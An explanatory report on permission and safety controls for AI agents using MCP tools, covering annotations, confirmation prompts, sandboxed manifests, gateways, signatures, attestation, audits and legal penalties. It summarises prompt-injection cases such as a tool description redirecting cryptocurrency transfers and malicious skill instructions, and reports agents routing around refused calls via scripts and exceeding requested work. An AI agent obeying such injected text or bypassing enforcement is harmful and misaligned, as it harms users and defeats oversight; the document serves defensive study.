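MCP specifies a safe default, which is that clients should treat a tool without annotations as destructive. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (Afsar, 2026) measured how often clients would need that default. The study drew 400 servers at random from 7,258 in the official registry that run on the user's computer and come from npm, a public library of JavaScript packages. Afsar tried to start each server once, without repairing it or supplying credentials. Of the 400 servers, 195 worked, 150 failed to start, 53 needed credentials and two were unavailable.

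Of the 2,766 tools on the working servers, 58.8% had no safety annotations. In a hand-picked set of 24 reference and popular servers, 16 of which worked, 41.5% of tools had none. Afsar attributes the difference to reference servers, whose developers tend to annotate their tools.

Of the 194 servers with at least one tool, 72 annotated every tool and 122 annotated none. A missing annotation therefore reflects the developer's habits more than the tool itself. A client that follows the default will treat a weather lookup on an unannotated server the same way as a file deletion.

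One server had 300 tools, more than a tenth of the total, so its developer's choice of whether to annotate them could alone move the 58.8% figure by 11 percentage points. The sample also leaves out servers that run only remotely, which make up half of the registry. In *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) found annotations on only 325 of 1,856 tools from 100 popular servers, so 82% had none. This is some evidence against the idea that well-known servers are better annotated, but both studies found that most tools lack annotations.

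### Who asks before a destructive call

A default has no effect unless some program acts on it. Under MCP, the application can show the user a prompt before it forwards a call. The server can also use a feature called elicitation to send a question for the application to show the user. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured both in *When Neither Side Confirms*. They count a tool as destructive if it can irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands.

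For the servers, the team sampled 1,000 code repositories from the official registry:

| What the server does before a destructive action | Estimated share of destructive tools |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 70% |
| Sends an annotation that calls the tool destructive, but asks nobody | 20% |
| Requires a confirmation that the model can supply itself | 8.9% |
| Asks the user, but goes ahead if the application cannot relay the question | 0.2% |
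| Refuses unless a person has answered | 0.5% |

The first two rows give the main estimate, that 90% of destructive tools have no server-side confirmation (95% confidence interval 82% to 95%). The third row covers tools with an input such as "confirm", which the model can set to true itself.

Language models labelled the tools, and two human annotators agreed with them on the type of confirmation for 58 of 60 tools. Finding the tools was less reliable, as the team's search program missed 83% of the destructive tools in 40 repositories that the team listed in full. Yao and colleagues corrected for this, so the 90% depends heavily on those 40 repositories. The split between the first two rows is very uncertain, but their sum stays between 87% and 91% if any one of the 40 is left out.

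The team then traced what happens to an ordinary tool call in 41 open-source hosts, its term for the applications and developer kits that run the model and forward its calls. By default, 32 had no approval step, including 16 of the 25 applications and all 16 developer kits. Seven asked the user for approval. Codex CLI, a coding agent, decided based on the tool's annotations, and Qwen Code, another coding agent, left the decision to a language model. In the other 39 hosts, annotations marking a tool as destructive made no difference.

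Developers of servers and client applications often rely on each other to ask users for confirmation. The maintainers of a server for the mapping program QGIS switched off its confirmations by default "because MCP clients gate destructive tool calls themselves". Another server's tool for deleting a whole database asks the user first, but goes ahead if the application cannot relay the question. Cline and LibreChat, two popular applications, neither relay such questions nor show their own prompt by default, so the tool would delete the database without the user's confirmation.

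When Yao and colleagues paired each sampled destructive tool with each of the 25 applications, 60.7% of the pairs had no enforced human approval. The share falls to 47.5% when they add seven closed-source products that they assessed from documentation, including Claude Code and Cursor. They weight every application equally, however many people use it, so neither figure is a share of the calls that agents make.

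### What a safer default would cost

Yao and colleagues also calculated what would happen under three other defaults. The figures are for the 25 applications:

| Default | Destructive tools that run without approval | Destructive tools that the server refuses to run | Harmless tools that trigger a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current settings | 60.7% | 0.7% | 32.5% |
| Every application relays servers' questions | 56.7% | 0% | 35.2% |
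| Every application prompts unless an annotation calls the tool safe | 5.4% | 0.7% | 82.6% |
| Every destructive tool refuses unless a person answers | 0% | 71.0% | 32.5% |

Relaying servers' questions achieves little because so few servers ask any. Prompting for every tool not annotated as safe works far better. In the remaining 5.4% of pairs, the tool is annotated as read-only or non-destructive and the server asks no questions. Including the tools that the search program missed raises this share to at least 10.6% across all 41 hosts. Some of these annotations may be correct, because the language models counted a few reversible actions, such as renaming a project, as destructive. The others are false, and a developer can add a false annotation with a single line.

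An application could reduce this gap by skipping the prompt only for tools marked read-only. It would then show the prompt for a deletion tool falsely marked non-destructive, but not for one falsely marked read-only.

The drawback is that the last column rises from 32.5% to 82.6%. That column covers only tools that the search program flagged as possibly destructive and the reviewing models then classified as harmless. The rule would also trigger prompts for unflagged lookup tools whose developers had not annotated them.

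The last default, under which servers refuse, would disable most destructive tools because most applications do not relay the server's question. A server would refuse even when the user had just approved the call in the application, since it cannot see that approval. Yao and colleagues suggest that applications declare whether they obtain human approval, so that a server needs to refuse only when nobody was asked, though the server would then depend on that declaration.

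### Manifests that a sandbox enforces

Blocking undeclared actions needs fewer prompts, but it requires a list of permitted actions and a program that enforces it. Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2025), in *AgentBound*, adapted Android's permission system to MCP servers. It works in four steps:

1. The developer ships the server with a manifest, a file that lists the general capabilities it needs, such as reading files or making outgoing connections.
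2. When an agent starts the server, the user ties each capability to a particular folder, web address or environment variable. If the agent requests something that the manifest does not cover, AgentBound stops the launch.
3. The server runs in a container, an isolated environment that starts with no privileges. The container holds only the folders and variables the user granted, and a firewall controls its connections.
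4. Any other access fails, whatever the server's code or the model attempts.

As with Android apps, a reviewer can therefore treat the manifest as an upper limit.

Most existing servers have no manifest, so the team had language models draft them from the source code of 296 popular servers. It sent 96 drafts to the servers' developers. About 71 did not reply, 17 accepted the draft, four rejected it and four were still discussing it. The paper's accuracy figure of 80.9% matches 17 acceptances out of the 21 drafts that were either accepted or rejected, which is a small sample. In a second check, two team members wrote manifests by hand for 48 servers, and the drafts matched the handwritten versions on 787 of 816 entries (96%). Of the 29 differences, 23 were capabilities missing from the draft. Enforcing the manifest would expose these omissions because the affected functions would break.

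Bühler and colleagues also ran 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections. AgentBound stopped eight of the attacks and part of a ninth. In one of the eight, a maps server's code replaced Google's address with an attacker's, and the firewall blocked the connection. The five attacks that succeeded stayed within the granted permissions or did not touch the computer's files, network or programs. The team wrote or checked every manifest itself and a tester granted the permissions, so these tests show what AgentBound can stop when the manifests are good.

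The container added about 0.1 to 0.4 seconds when a server started and, on average, less than a millisecond to each operation after that, so speed is a weak objection to this kind of enforcement.

### Skills and gateways

SkillGuard, the permission system from Pan and colleagues, applies the same idea to agent skills. Unlike the existing "allowed-tools" entry, its manifest restricts what a skill can do. SkillGuard denies every operation that nobody has explicitly authorised, and asks the user whether to allow sensitive ones once, allow them for the session or refuse them. Before the agent runs a shell command, a small helper agent works out which permissions the command and any script it calls would need.

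In tests with malicious instructions inserted into skill files, SkillGuard cut the share of successful attacks from 36.7% to 18.0% when the instructions were obvious and from 35.3% to 20.7% when they blended in with the skill. About half of the previously successful attacks still worked, and SkillGuard used 24.7% more tokens, the units of text that models process and providers charge for. Pan and colleagues conclude that some high-risk permissions need finer limits, such as lists of approved destinations. A skill allowed to send data to any website can also send it to an attacker's.

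A company can also put a gateway between the agent and its tools. The one in *Prompts Don't Protect* (2026) shows the model only the tools that the agent's role permits. It checks again when a call arrives, so the model cannot use a hidden tool even if it guesses the tool's name or reads it in a malicious document. *Governed MCP* (2026) describes a gateway in the computer's operating system that denies any call to an unknown tool. This gateway checks the agent's permission level in about a millionth of a second.

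Not every gateway has a safe default. *AEGIS* (2026) describes one that classifies tools in advance and checks each call against the limits for the tool's class. If the gateway has no stored classification for a tool, it treats the call as out of scope and does not apply the policy. Tools added after the classification, which reviewers know least about, could therefore escape the limits.

### The undeclared payment call

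Suppose the company turns the invoice agent's BOM into enforced limits and the agent then tries to send a payment. The result depends on where the company enforces them:

| Enforcement point | Limit based on the declaration | What happens to the payment |
|---|---|---|
| Container around the finance tools | Connections to the finance system only | It goes through, because drafts and payments use the same address |
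| Gateway for tool calls | Calls to the two listed tools only | It fails, unless draft_payment itself can send payments |
| Finance system | A token that is good only for drafts | It fails, whichever tool sends the request |

The container still protects the company's other systems, but it cannot distinguish a payment from a draft. The gateway rejects the call because nobody declared the payment tool. The developer then has to add the tool to the BOM, which gives a reviewer the chance to ask for an approval gate. If the developer had hidden the tool on purpose, the gateway's log would show the rejected call.

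The narrow token stops the agent from sending payments whatever the BOM lists, which makes the false entry "payment drafts only" true. This works only if the finance system offers such a token and the agent has no other credential that can send payments.

### Excessive requests and misused access

Pandey and colleagues note that enforcement can lead developers to request more access than they need. If the gateway refuses a few of the invoice agent's calls, the developer might declare "all finance operations", and the gateway would allow payments. *MCP-38* describes a slower version of this problem, in which servers request more access for each new feature and keep it after the feature is removed.

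Reviewers may find excessive requests hard to spot because even ordinary servers need a lot of access. In the manifests that Bühler and colleagues generated, 83% of servers needed outgoing connections and 80% needed to read environment variables, where keys are often stored. A reviewer cannot refuse every server that requests both, so protection depends on which addresses and variables the user lets each server access.

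An agent can also do harm with access it properly holds. In one test that AgentBound failed, a clock server's description told the model to send cryptocurrency transfers to a different recipient whenever it used another server's wallet tool. The transfer used a permitted tool and a permitted address, so AgentBound did not block it. The invoice agent could likewise draft a payment to a fraudster's account without exceeding its permission to draft. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) reports that permissions for single calls cannot catch sensitive content sent as an ordinary input to an authorised destination. For example, a permission to email suppliers would not stop the invoice agent from pasting salaries into the message.

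Misuse can happen without an attacker. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, several participants described agents that stayed inside the allowed workspace but did more than they were asked to do.

### Routes around the enforcement point

According to *Let the Agent Do It?*, agents look for another way to proceed after a refusal. If the gateway refuses a payment, the invoice agent might write a script that sends the same request directly to the finance system. The script would succeed if it could read the token, so the company should store the token in the gateway and set the finance system to accept requests only from the gateway.

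AgentBound covers MCP servers but not the tools built into the agent's own application, such as a shell or browser. It also relies on Docker to run its containers, and an attacker who found a flaw in Docker could escape them. These are failures of complete mediation, and the manifest doesn't show them. Before relying on a manifest as an upper limit on what an agent can do, a reviewer needs to find out which of the agent's actions pass through the program that enforces it.

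### Users who approve everything

A prompt protects the user only if the user reads it. Suppose people approve a share c of prompts without reading them. Under the rule that applications prompt for every tool not annotated as safe, the share of destructive pairs that nobody really checks is:

5.4% + 94.6% × c

Even if people read every prompt they see today, 60.7% of pairs go unchecked. On these figures, the new rule does better as long as c stays below about 58%. The extra prompts could raise c, and a user who turns off all prompts raises it to 100%.

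*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files. Problems with user review contributed to the damage in 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt did not show what the action would do. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

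Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested five commercial agents and found that most either prompted the user often or let a language model review actions with little transparency. They found no way to set permissions for the remote browser in ChatGPT's agent mode. None of the 21 research proposals they surveyed fully combined low user effort, formally precise rules, and enforcement that does not depend on a language model's judgment.

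Some systems learn from the user's earlier decisions. The model in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) predicted users' choices with 94.4% accuracy when its confidence was high and 66.9% when it had no history for the user. But the study also found that users grant too much access, so a system that predicts their choices accurately will also repeat their mistakes. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) limits that risk with prohibitions that the user's later decisions cannot override, such as a ban on sending login keys to outside networks.

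Sandboxes can also reduce the number of permission prompts, since an agent can act freely where it can do little damage. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites a report from Anthropic that automatic approval inside a sandbox cut prompts in Claude Code by 84%. Removing these prompts is safe only if the sandbox is configured correctly. Anthropic's cybersecurity tests also relied on an environment that was supposed to be isolated, but its connection to the internet was open.

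## Signatures, audits and legal penalties

A company can enforce limits only on systems it controls. If a vendor runs an invoice agent on its own servers, a company that buys the agent has to take at least part of the agent BOM on trust. It can still find out who wrote the BOM, whether anyone else has checked the entries, and what the vendor stands to lose if they are false.

Four kinds of cryptographic proof can support a declaration:

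| Proof | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | The holder of a particular key signed this text, and nobody has changed it since | Whether the text is true |
| Hash fixed at approval | The description is the same as when the customer approved it | Whether the code is the same |
| Build attestation | A particular build system made this file from these inputs | Whether the inputs are safe, and whether the operator runs this file |
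| Remote attestation | A particular computer has loaded this code | Whether the code does what its description claims, and what other systems do with its requests |

### A signed false entry

A client reads an A2A agent card before it has any reason to trust the agent. According to *Card Signing*, part of the documentation for the agent-building framework AG2, someone who tampered with the card could redirect the client's calls to another computer, remove a login requirement or list abilities the agent lacks. A signature lets the client detect such changes.

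To sign a card, the operator's software first puts it into a canonical form, with the entries in a fixed order and with fixed spacing, so that the same content always produces the same text. It then signs this text, d, with a private key. The client checks the signature, s, with the matching public key:

s = Sign(private key, d)

result = Verify(public key, d, s)

Neither formula includes the agent's behaviour, so the result is the same whether the card is true or false. The same is true of an agent BOM. If the invoice agent's developer signs the entry "payment drafts only", the check succeeds even though the token gives access to the whole finance system. If a customer then corrects the entry to "full access", the check fails because the text no longer matches the signature.

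A valid signature also offers little assurance until the client knows whose key produced it. The Agentic AI Foundation explains that the signature identifies the key and the address where the client can fetch it. A forger could therefore write a false card, sign it with their own key and supply the address of that key. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, a vendor's blog post, advises clients to have a policy on which signers to accept, how to obtain their keys and what to do when a signer revokes a key or card.

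Signing cards and checking signatures are both optional. If a client accepts unsigned cards, an attacker can remove the signature. An old card's signature also stays valid after the operator corrects the card, so an attacker could serve the old one to a client that doesn't check the version or date.

A signature makes it easier to hold the declarer accountable. A customer who discovers the undeclared payment tool can prove that the developer, or somebody with the developer's key, listed only two tools. Without a signature, the developer could claim that someone else had altered the file.

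### Unchanged text, changed code

MCP does not require servers to prove their identity cryptographically or to protect their content against changes. According to *MCP-38*, clients trust a server because of its web address or its location on the user's computer. A cautious client can store a hash of a tool's description when the user approves the tool, and compare it with the current description before each call. Here is how that would work if another company hosted the invoice agent's draft_payment tool:

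| Change after approval | Hash of the description | Is the description still true? |
|---|---|---|
| The host rewords the description, and the tool works as before | Different | Yes |
| The host changes the code so that drafts under €500 go out as payments, and keeps the description | Same | No |
| The host makes the same change to the code and describes it | Different | Yes |

The hash check raises an alarm only in the two cases where the description is true. The alarm in the third case is still useful, because the user had approved a tool that did not send payments. MCP-38 uses the term "rug pull" for a change in a server's behaviour after the first audit.

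If the server runs on the customer's own computer, the customer can hash the whole software package, and the hash will change if the code does. This doesn't work for a remote server, because the customer never receives its code. It also fails if the local package only passes requests to a remote service.

### Letting the platform write the record

A build attestation is a signed statement of how a piece of software was built. It is more convincing coming from the system that did the work than from the developer. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman et al., 2026) applies this idea to training AI models. The developer uploads a dataset, a base model and settings to a shared platform. The platform trains the model in a container, records the inputs, settings, software environment and outputs, and hashes each file. It puts the hashes into a record that follows in-toto, a framework for documenting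 the steps in a software supply chain. It then generates an AI bill of materials and signs both documents. Anyone with the platform's public key can check the signatures and compare a file with its recorded hash.

Since the platform writes these entries, the developer has far fewer opportunities to omit or falsify anything. This works only if developers cannot run their own code on the platform, because such code could bypass the recording. The prototype therefore accepts only approved training routines, currently classification and regression tasks in the machine-learning library TensorFlow. Generating the bill of materials was fast, taking about 0.4 seconds on average whether training took 13 seconds or nearly four minutes.

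The record identifies the dataset the platform used, but not whether it was suitable. Vandendriessche and colleagues acknowledge that poisoned or biased contents in a well-formed dataset would go undetected. They also suggest recording consent and licensing as verifiable fields. But a hash can only confirm that a dataset is the same file, not that the people whose data it contains agreed to its use.

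A similar platform for agents could record that the invoice agent's release contains code for sending payments, which would expose the silent omission in its BOM. It could not record the token's scope if the customer supplies the token after the build.

Customers would also have to trust whoever runs the platform. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest that a government consumer protection agency could back it. An attacker who stole the platform's signing key could forge records, and the tools the platform uses may have faults. Pranav V, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents*, cite Thompson's argument that anyone who runs a compiled program relies on the compilers and tools that produced it, which they cannot directly inspect. The same problem arises when one agent writes code from another agent's plan, because a mistake in the plan can end up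 in the finished program. A build attestation could list both agents without revealing the mistake.

### Which code is running

An operator could publish one program and run another. Remote attestation uses hardware to detect this. As the software loads, a security chip or a protected part of the processor calculates its hash. The hardware signs this hash together with a fresh random number from the customer, using a key that the operator should not be able to extract. The random number prevents the operator from reusing an old signature. The customer then compares the hash with that of the version reviewers examined.

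Several projects use such hardware to document model training. AICert, for example, uses a security chip to link the training settings and dataset hashes to the finished model. Vandendriessche and colleagues chose not to rely on such hardware. They object to its cost and the dependence on particular suppliers, and note that researchers have repeatedly found information leaks from the protected areas of processors.

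Remote attestation would reveal the new code in the hosted draft_payment tool because its hash would differ from the approved one. It would not reveal the change if the server read the €500 rule from a settings file that the hardware did not measure, or if the change were made in the finance system.

### Grading claims by their evidence

None of these proofs shows that an approval gate works. For that, somebody has to test it, and a reader has good reason to give more weight to a test by an outsider. Naik, Poudel and colleagues (2026), in *AgentStripes*, a grading scheme for agents published in October, build this into the score. They cover 40 capabilities, such as keeping credentials out of the published code or waiting for approval before an action with real-world effects. Each capability gets a rating r from 0 to 3 for how well the agent achieves it, and a separate credit e for the strength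 of the evidence. It then counts towards the score as:

c = (r ÷ 3) × e

The weighted average of these values determines the agent's level, from 0 to 7 "stripes". There is also a cap, set by the weakest evidence for any of up to five safety behaviours, including approval before consequential actions:

| Source of the evidence | Credit | Highest possible level |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | 0.50 | 2 |
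| Code or configuration | 0.70 | 2 |
| The developer's own test runs, checked for integrity | 0.85 | 4 |
| A published test suite that anyone can rerun | 0.95 | 6 |
| The assessor's own tests | 1.00 | 6 |
| Tests by a third party independent of developer and assessor | 1.00 | 7 |

If the invoice agent's documentation describes an excellent approval gate (rated 3), the gate counts for 0.50. An adequate gate (rated 2) that the assessor finds in the code counts for only 0.47. Naik and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and report ratings and evidence separately. The cap is the better safeguard because documentation alone cannot take an agent past level 2.

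Developers could fabricate records of their own test runs. The scheme requires these records to match the assessed version of the code, and the assessor repeats a random sample of the runs if the agent can be run. Fabricated records that pass these checks could still take an agent to level 4, but no higher.

To show that an approval gate works, the tests must reach every tool with real-world effects at least once, and the gate must hold in at least five repetitions of every scenario. The assessor should list those tools from the source code, not from the agent's BOM.

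Naik and colleagues applied the scheme to 30 public code repositories, using language models as judges. They did not run any of the agents, so none could exceed level 2. One reached level 2 and 17 reached level 1. The levels of the other 12 could not be determined because the judges lacked some of the necessary files. For these agents, the scheme reports the lower end of the possible range as the headline level. The scheme's score is more lenient because it usually leaves out capabilities the judges could not assess, which has the same drawback as dropping blank fields from a risk score.

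When a new panel judged the same files, 27 of the 30 agents kept their level. In another comparison, only 11 of 22 agents kept their level when the panel changed and, for most of them, the selection of files did too. The choice of files therefore matters, and a developer who controlled it could influence the result. The evidence for the scheme is still limited, because all the judges came from one family of models, no human raters checked them, and Naik and colleagues set the credits by their own judgment. Naik and colleagues advise against using a level as a certificate or as grounds for accepting an agent for deployment.

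### What an outside auditor needs

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets rules on access and independence for outside evaluators of general-purpose AI models, which most agents run on. Evaluators may get access to source code, model weights and the hosting infrastructure, and may inspect and change the system's state while they use it. Their access can include every level that the provider gives its own employees. The provider must not impose restrictions that materially impede the evaluation. The Commission can also make the provider switch off any logging that would track the evaluators' access, which makes it harder for the provider to see what they are testing.

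An auditor of the invoice agent would need access to the code and settings of the running version, and a test account in which to try sending a payment. The auditor should get the token's permissions from the finance system's administrator and the payment records from the bank, because the developer's copies may repeat the errors in the bill of materials. The developer must also have stated its claims precisely enough for the auditor to check them.

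When the Commission assesses whether an expert is independent, it considers shared ownership, management, staff and resources, as well as any contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. Experts must declare their interests, and a provider can raise concerns about an appointment. A recent contract does not automatically disqualify an expert, perhaps because most qualified people have worked for a provider. Still, an auditor has a reason to be lenient if the invoice agent's developer can hire and replace them. A customer could reduce this problem by choosing the auditor, even if the developer pays.

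Audits also go out of date. An AgentStripes result applies only to the version assessed and lapses with the next release. Even without a new release, the scheme requires a new assessment before anyone reuses a result more than 12 months old.

### When a false entry pays

Audits also change a declarer's incentives, because they make it more likely that a false entry will come to light. Let g be what the declarer gains by misreporting, p the probability of detection and F the penalty, including any lost business. Compared with telling the truth, misreporting brings an expected gain of g − pF. A declarer who weighs only money therefore reports truthfully if:

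p × F > g

Suppose the invoice agent's developer would lose a contract worth €40,000 in profit by admitting that the token gives access to the whole finance system:

| Probability of detection | Penalty | Expected penalty | More profitable choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | €200,000 | €10,000 | Misreporting |
| 25% | €200,000 | €50,000 | Telling the truth |
| 5% | €1,000,000 | €50,000 | Telling the truth |

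Making detection five times as likely has the same effect here as making the penalty five times as large. But a company cannot pay more than it has. If this developer's assets are worth only €100,000, a penalty of €1,000,000 is no more of a deterrent than one of €100,000, so the probability of detection would have to exceed 40% to deter it.

To detect a false entry, somebody has to notice it and then prove who made it. If customers notice 20% of false entries and can prove authorship in half of those cases, the probability of detection, p, is 10%. Signatures could raise p to almost 20%, but no further, because they don't help anyone notice that an entry is false. Omissions are harder to notice than false entries, so the penalty for them would have to be higher to have the same effect.

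Unreliable audits weaken the incentive to tell the truth. If honest declarers face a probability w of a wrongful penalty, the condition becomes:

(p − w) × F > g

If an audit penalises 25% of dishonest developers (p) and 10% of honest ones (w), a €200,000 penalty makes the expected penalty for misreporting only €30,000 higher than for honest reporting, so misreporting is profitable again. An audit that often penalises honest developers can therefore lead to more false entries even if it catches many dishonest ones.

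The calculation assumes that the declarer knows the truth. If a developer never checked the token, a penalty for negligence can still make checking worthwhile. With a 30% chance that the entry is wrong, a 5% chance of detection and a penalty of €200,000, not checking has an expected cost of €3,000, so a check that costs €1,000 would pay for itself. The developer could also avoid the penalty by writing "unknown".

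### Fines under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has two provisions that specifically punish inaccurate information. One is in Article 99, which activemind.legal reproduces, and the other is in Article 101, which appears on the European Commission's *Article 101* page:

| | Article 99(5) | Article 101 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can face a fine | Anyone replying to a national authority or a notified body, an organisation that assesses products for conformity | Providers of general-purpose AI models |
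| Breach | Incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request | The same in reply to a Commission request, whether intentional or negligent |
| Maximum fine | €7.5 million or, for a company, 1% of worldwide annual turnover | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |
| Applies since | August 2025 | August 2026 |
| Covers the invoice agent's list of tools | Only if an authority or notified body requests it | Not in the case of an ordinary agent developer |

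Both provisions cover incomplete information, so leaving the payment tool out of a reply could be a breach. But they apply only to replies to official requests, so a developer who publishes a false BOM or gives one to a customer breaches neither. If a national authority asked which tools the agent has and the developer sent the same BOM, Article 99(5) could apply.

Article 99 also sets fines for providers that breach their other duties, including those for high-risk systems. Most of the high-risk duties do not apply yet, and they would probably not cover the invoice agent.

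The maximum fine under Article 101 is large enough to matter to model providers. For a company with a worldwide turnover of €10 billion, it is €300 million. With a 10% chance of detection, the expected penalty would be at most €30 million, which could deter misreporting that gains the company less than that. The actual fine may be much lower, because the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the breach and keep the fine proportionate.

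The Commission has had the power to fine model providers since 2 August 2026, the general date of application in the text of the amending law from the Council of the European Union (2026). It adopted its procedural rules less than two weeks before that date. Before imposing a fine, it must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply, so a fine by the end of 2026 would require an unusually quick case. The provider's reply must be correct, complete and not misleading. The Commission can reopen a case that it closed on the basis of false or incomplete information. Member states are responsible for fines under Article 99 and must report them to the Commission every year, according to *Article 99 penalties*.

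California's SB 53, as enacted in 2025, prohibits developers of the most computationally demanding models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from those models, whether in public or in replies to officials. The largest developers face civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law does not cover an ordinary agent's list of tools either.

A contract can cover cases that these laws leave out. The buyer of the invoice agent could require the vendor to sign the BOM, guarantee that its list of tools is complete and pay a fixed sum if the buyer finds an unlisted tool. If the vendor gains €40,000 by hiding the payment tool and the buyer has a one-in-ten chance of finding it, the fixed sum would have to exceed €400,000 to make hiding it unprofitable.
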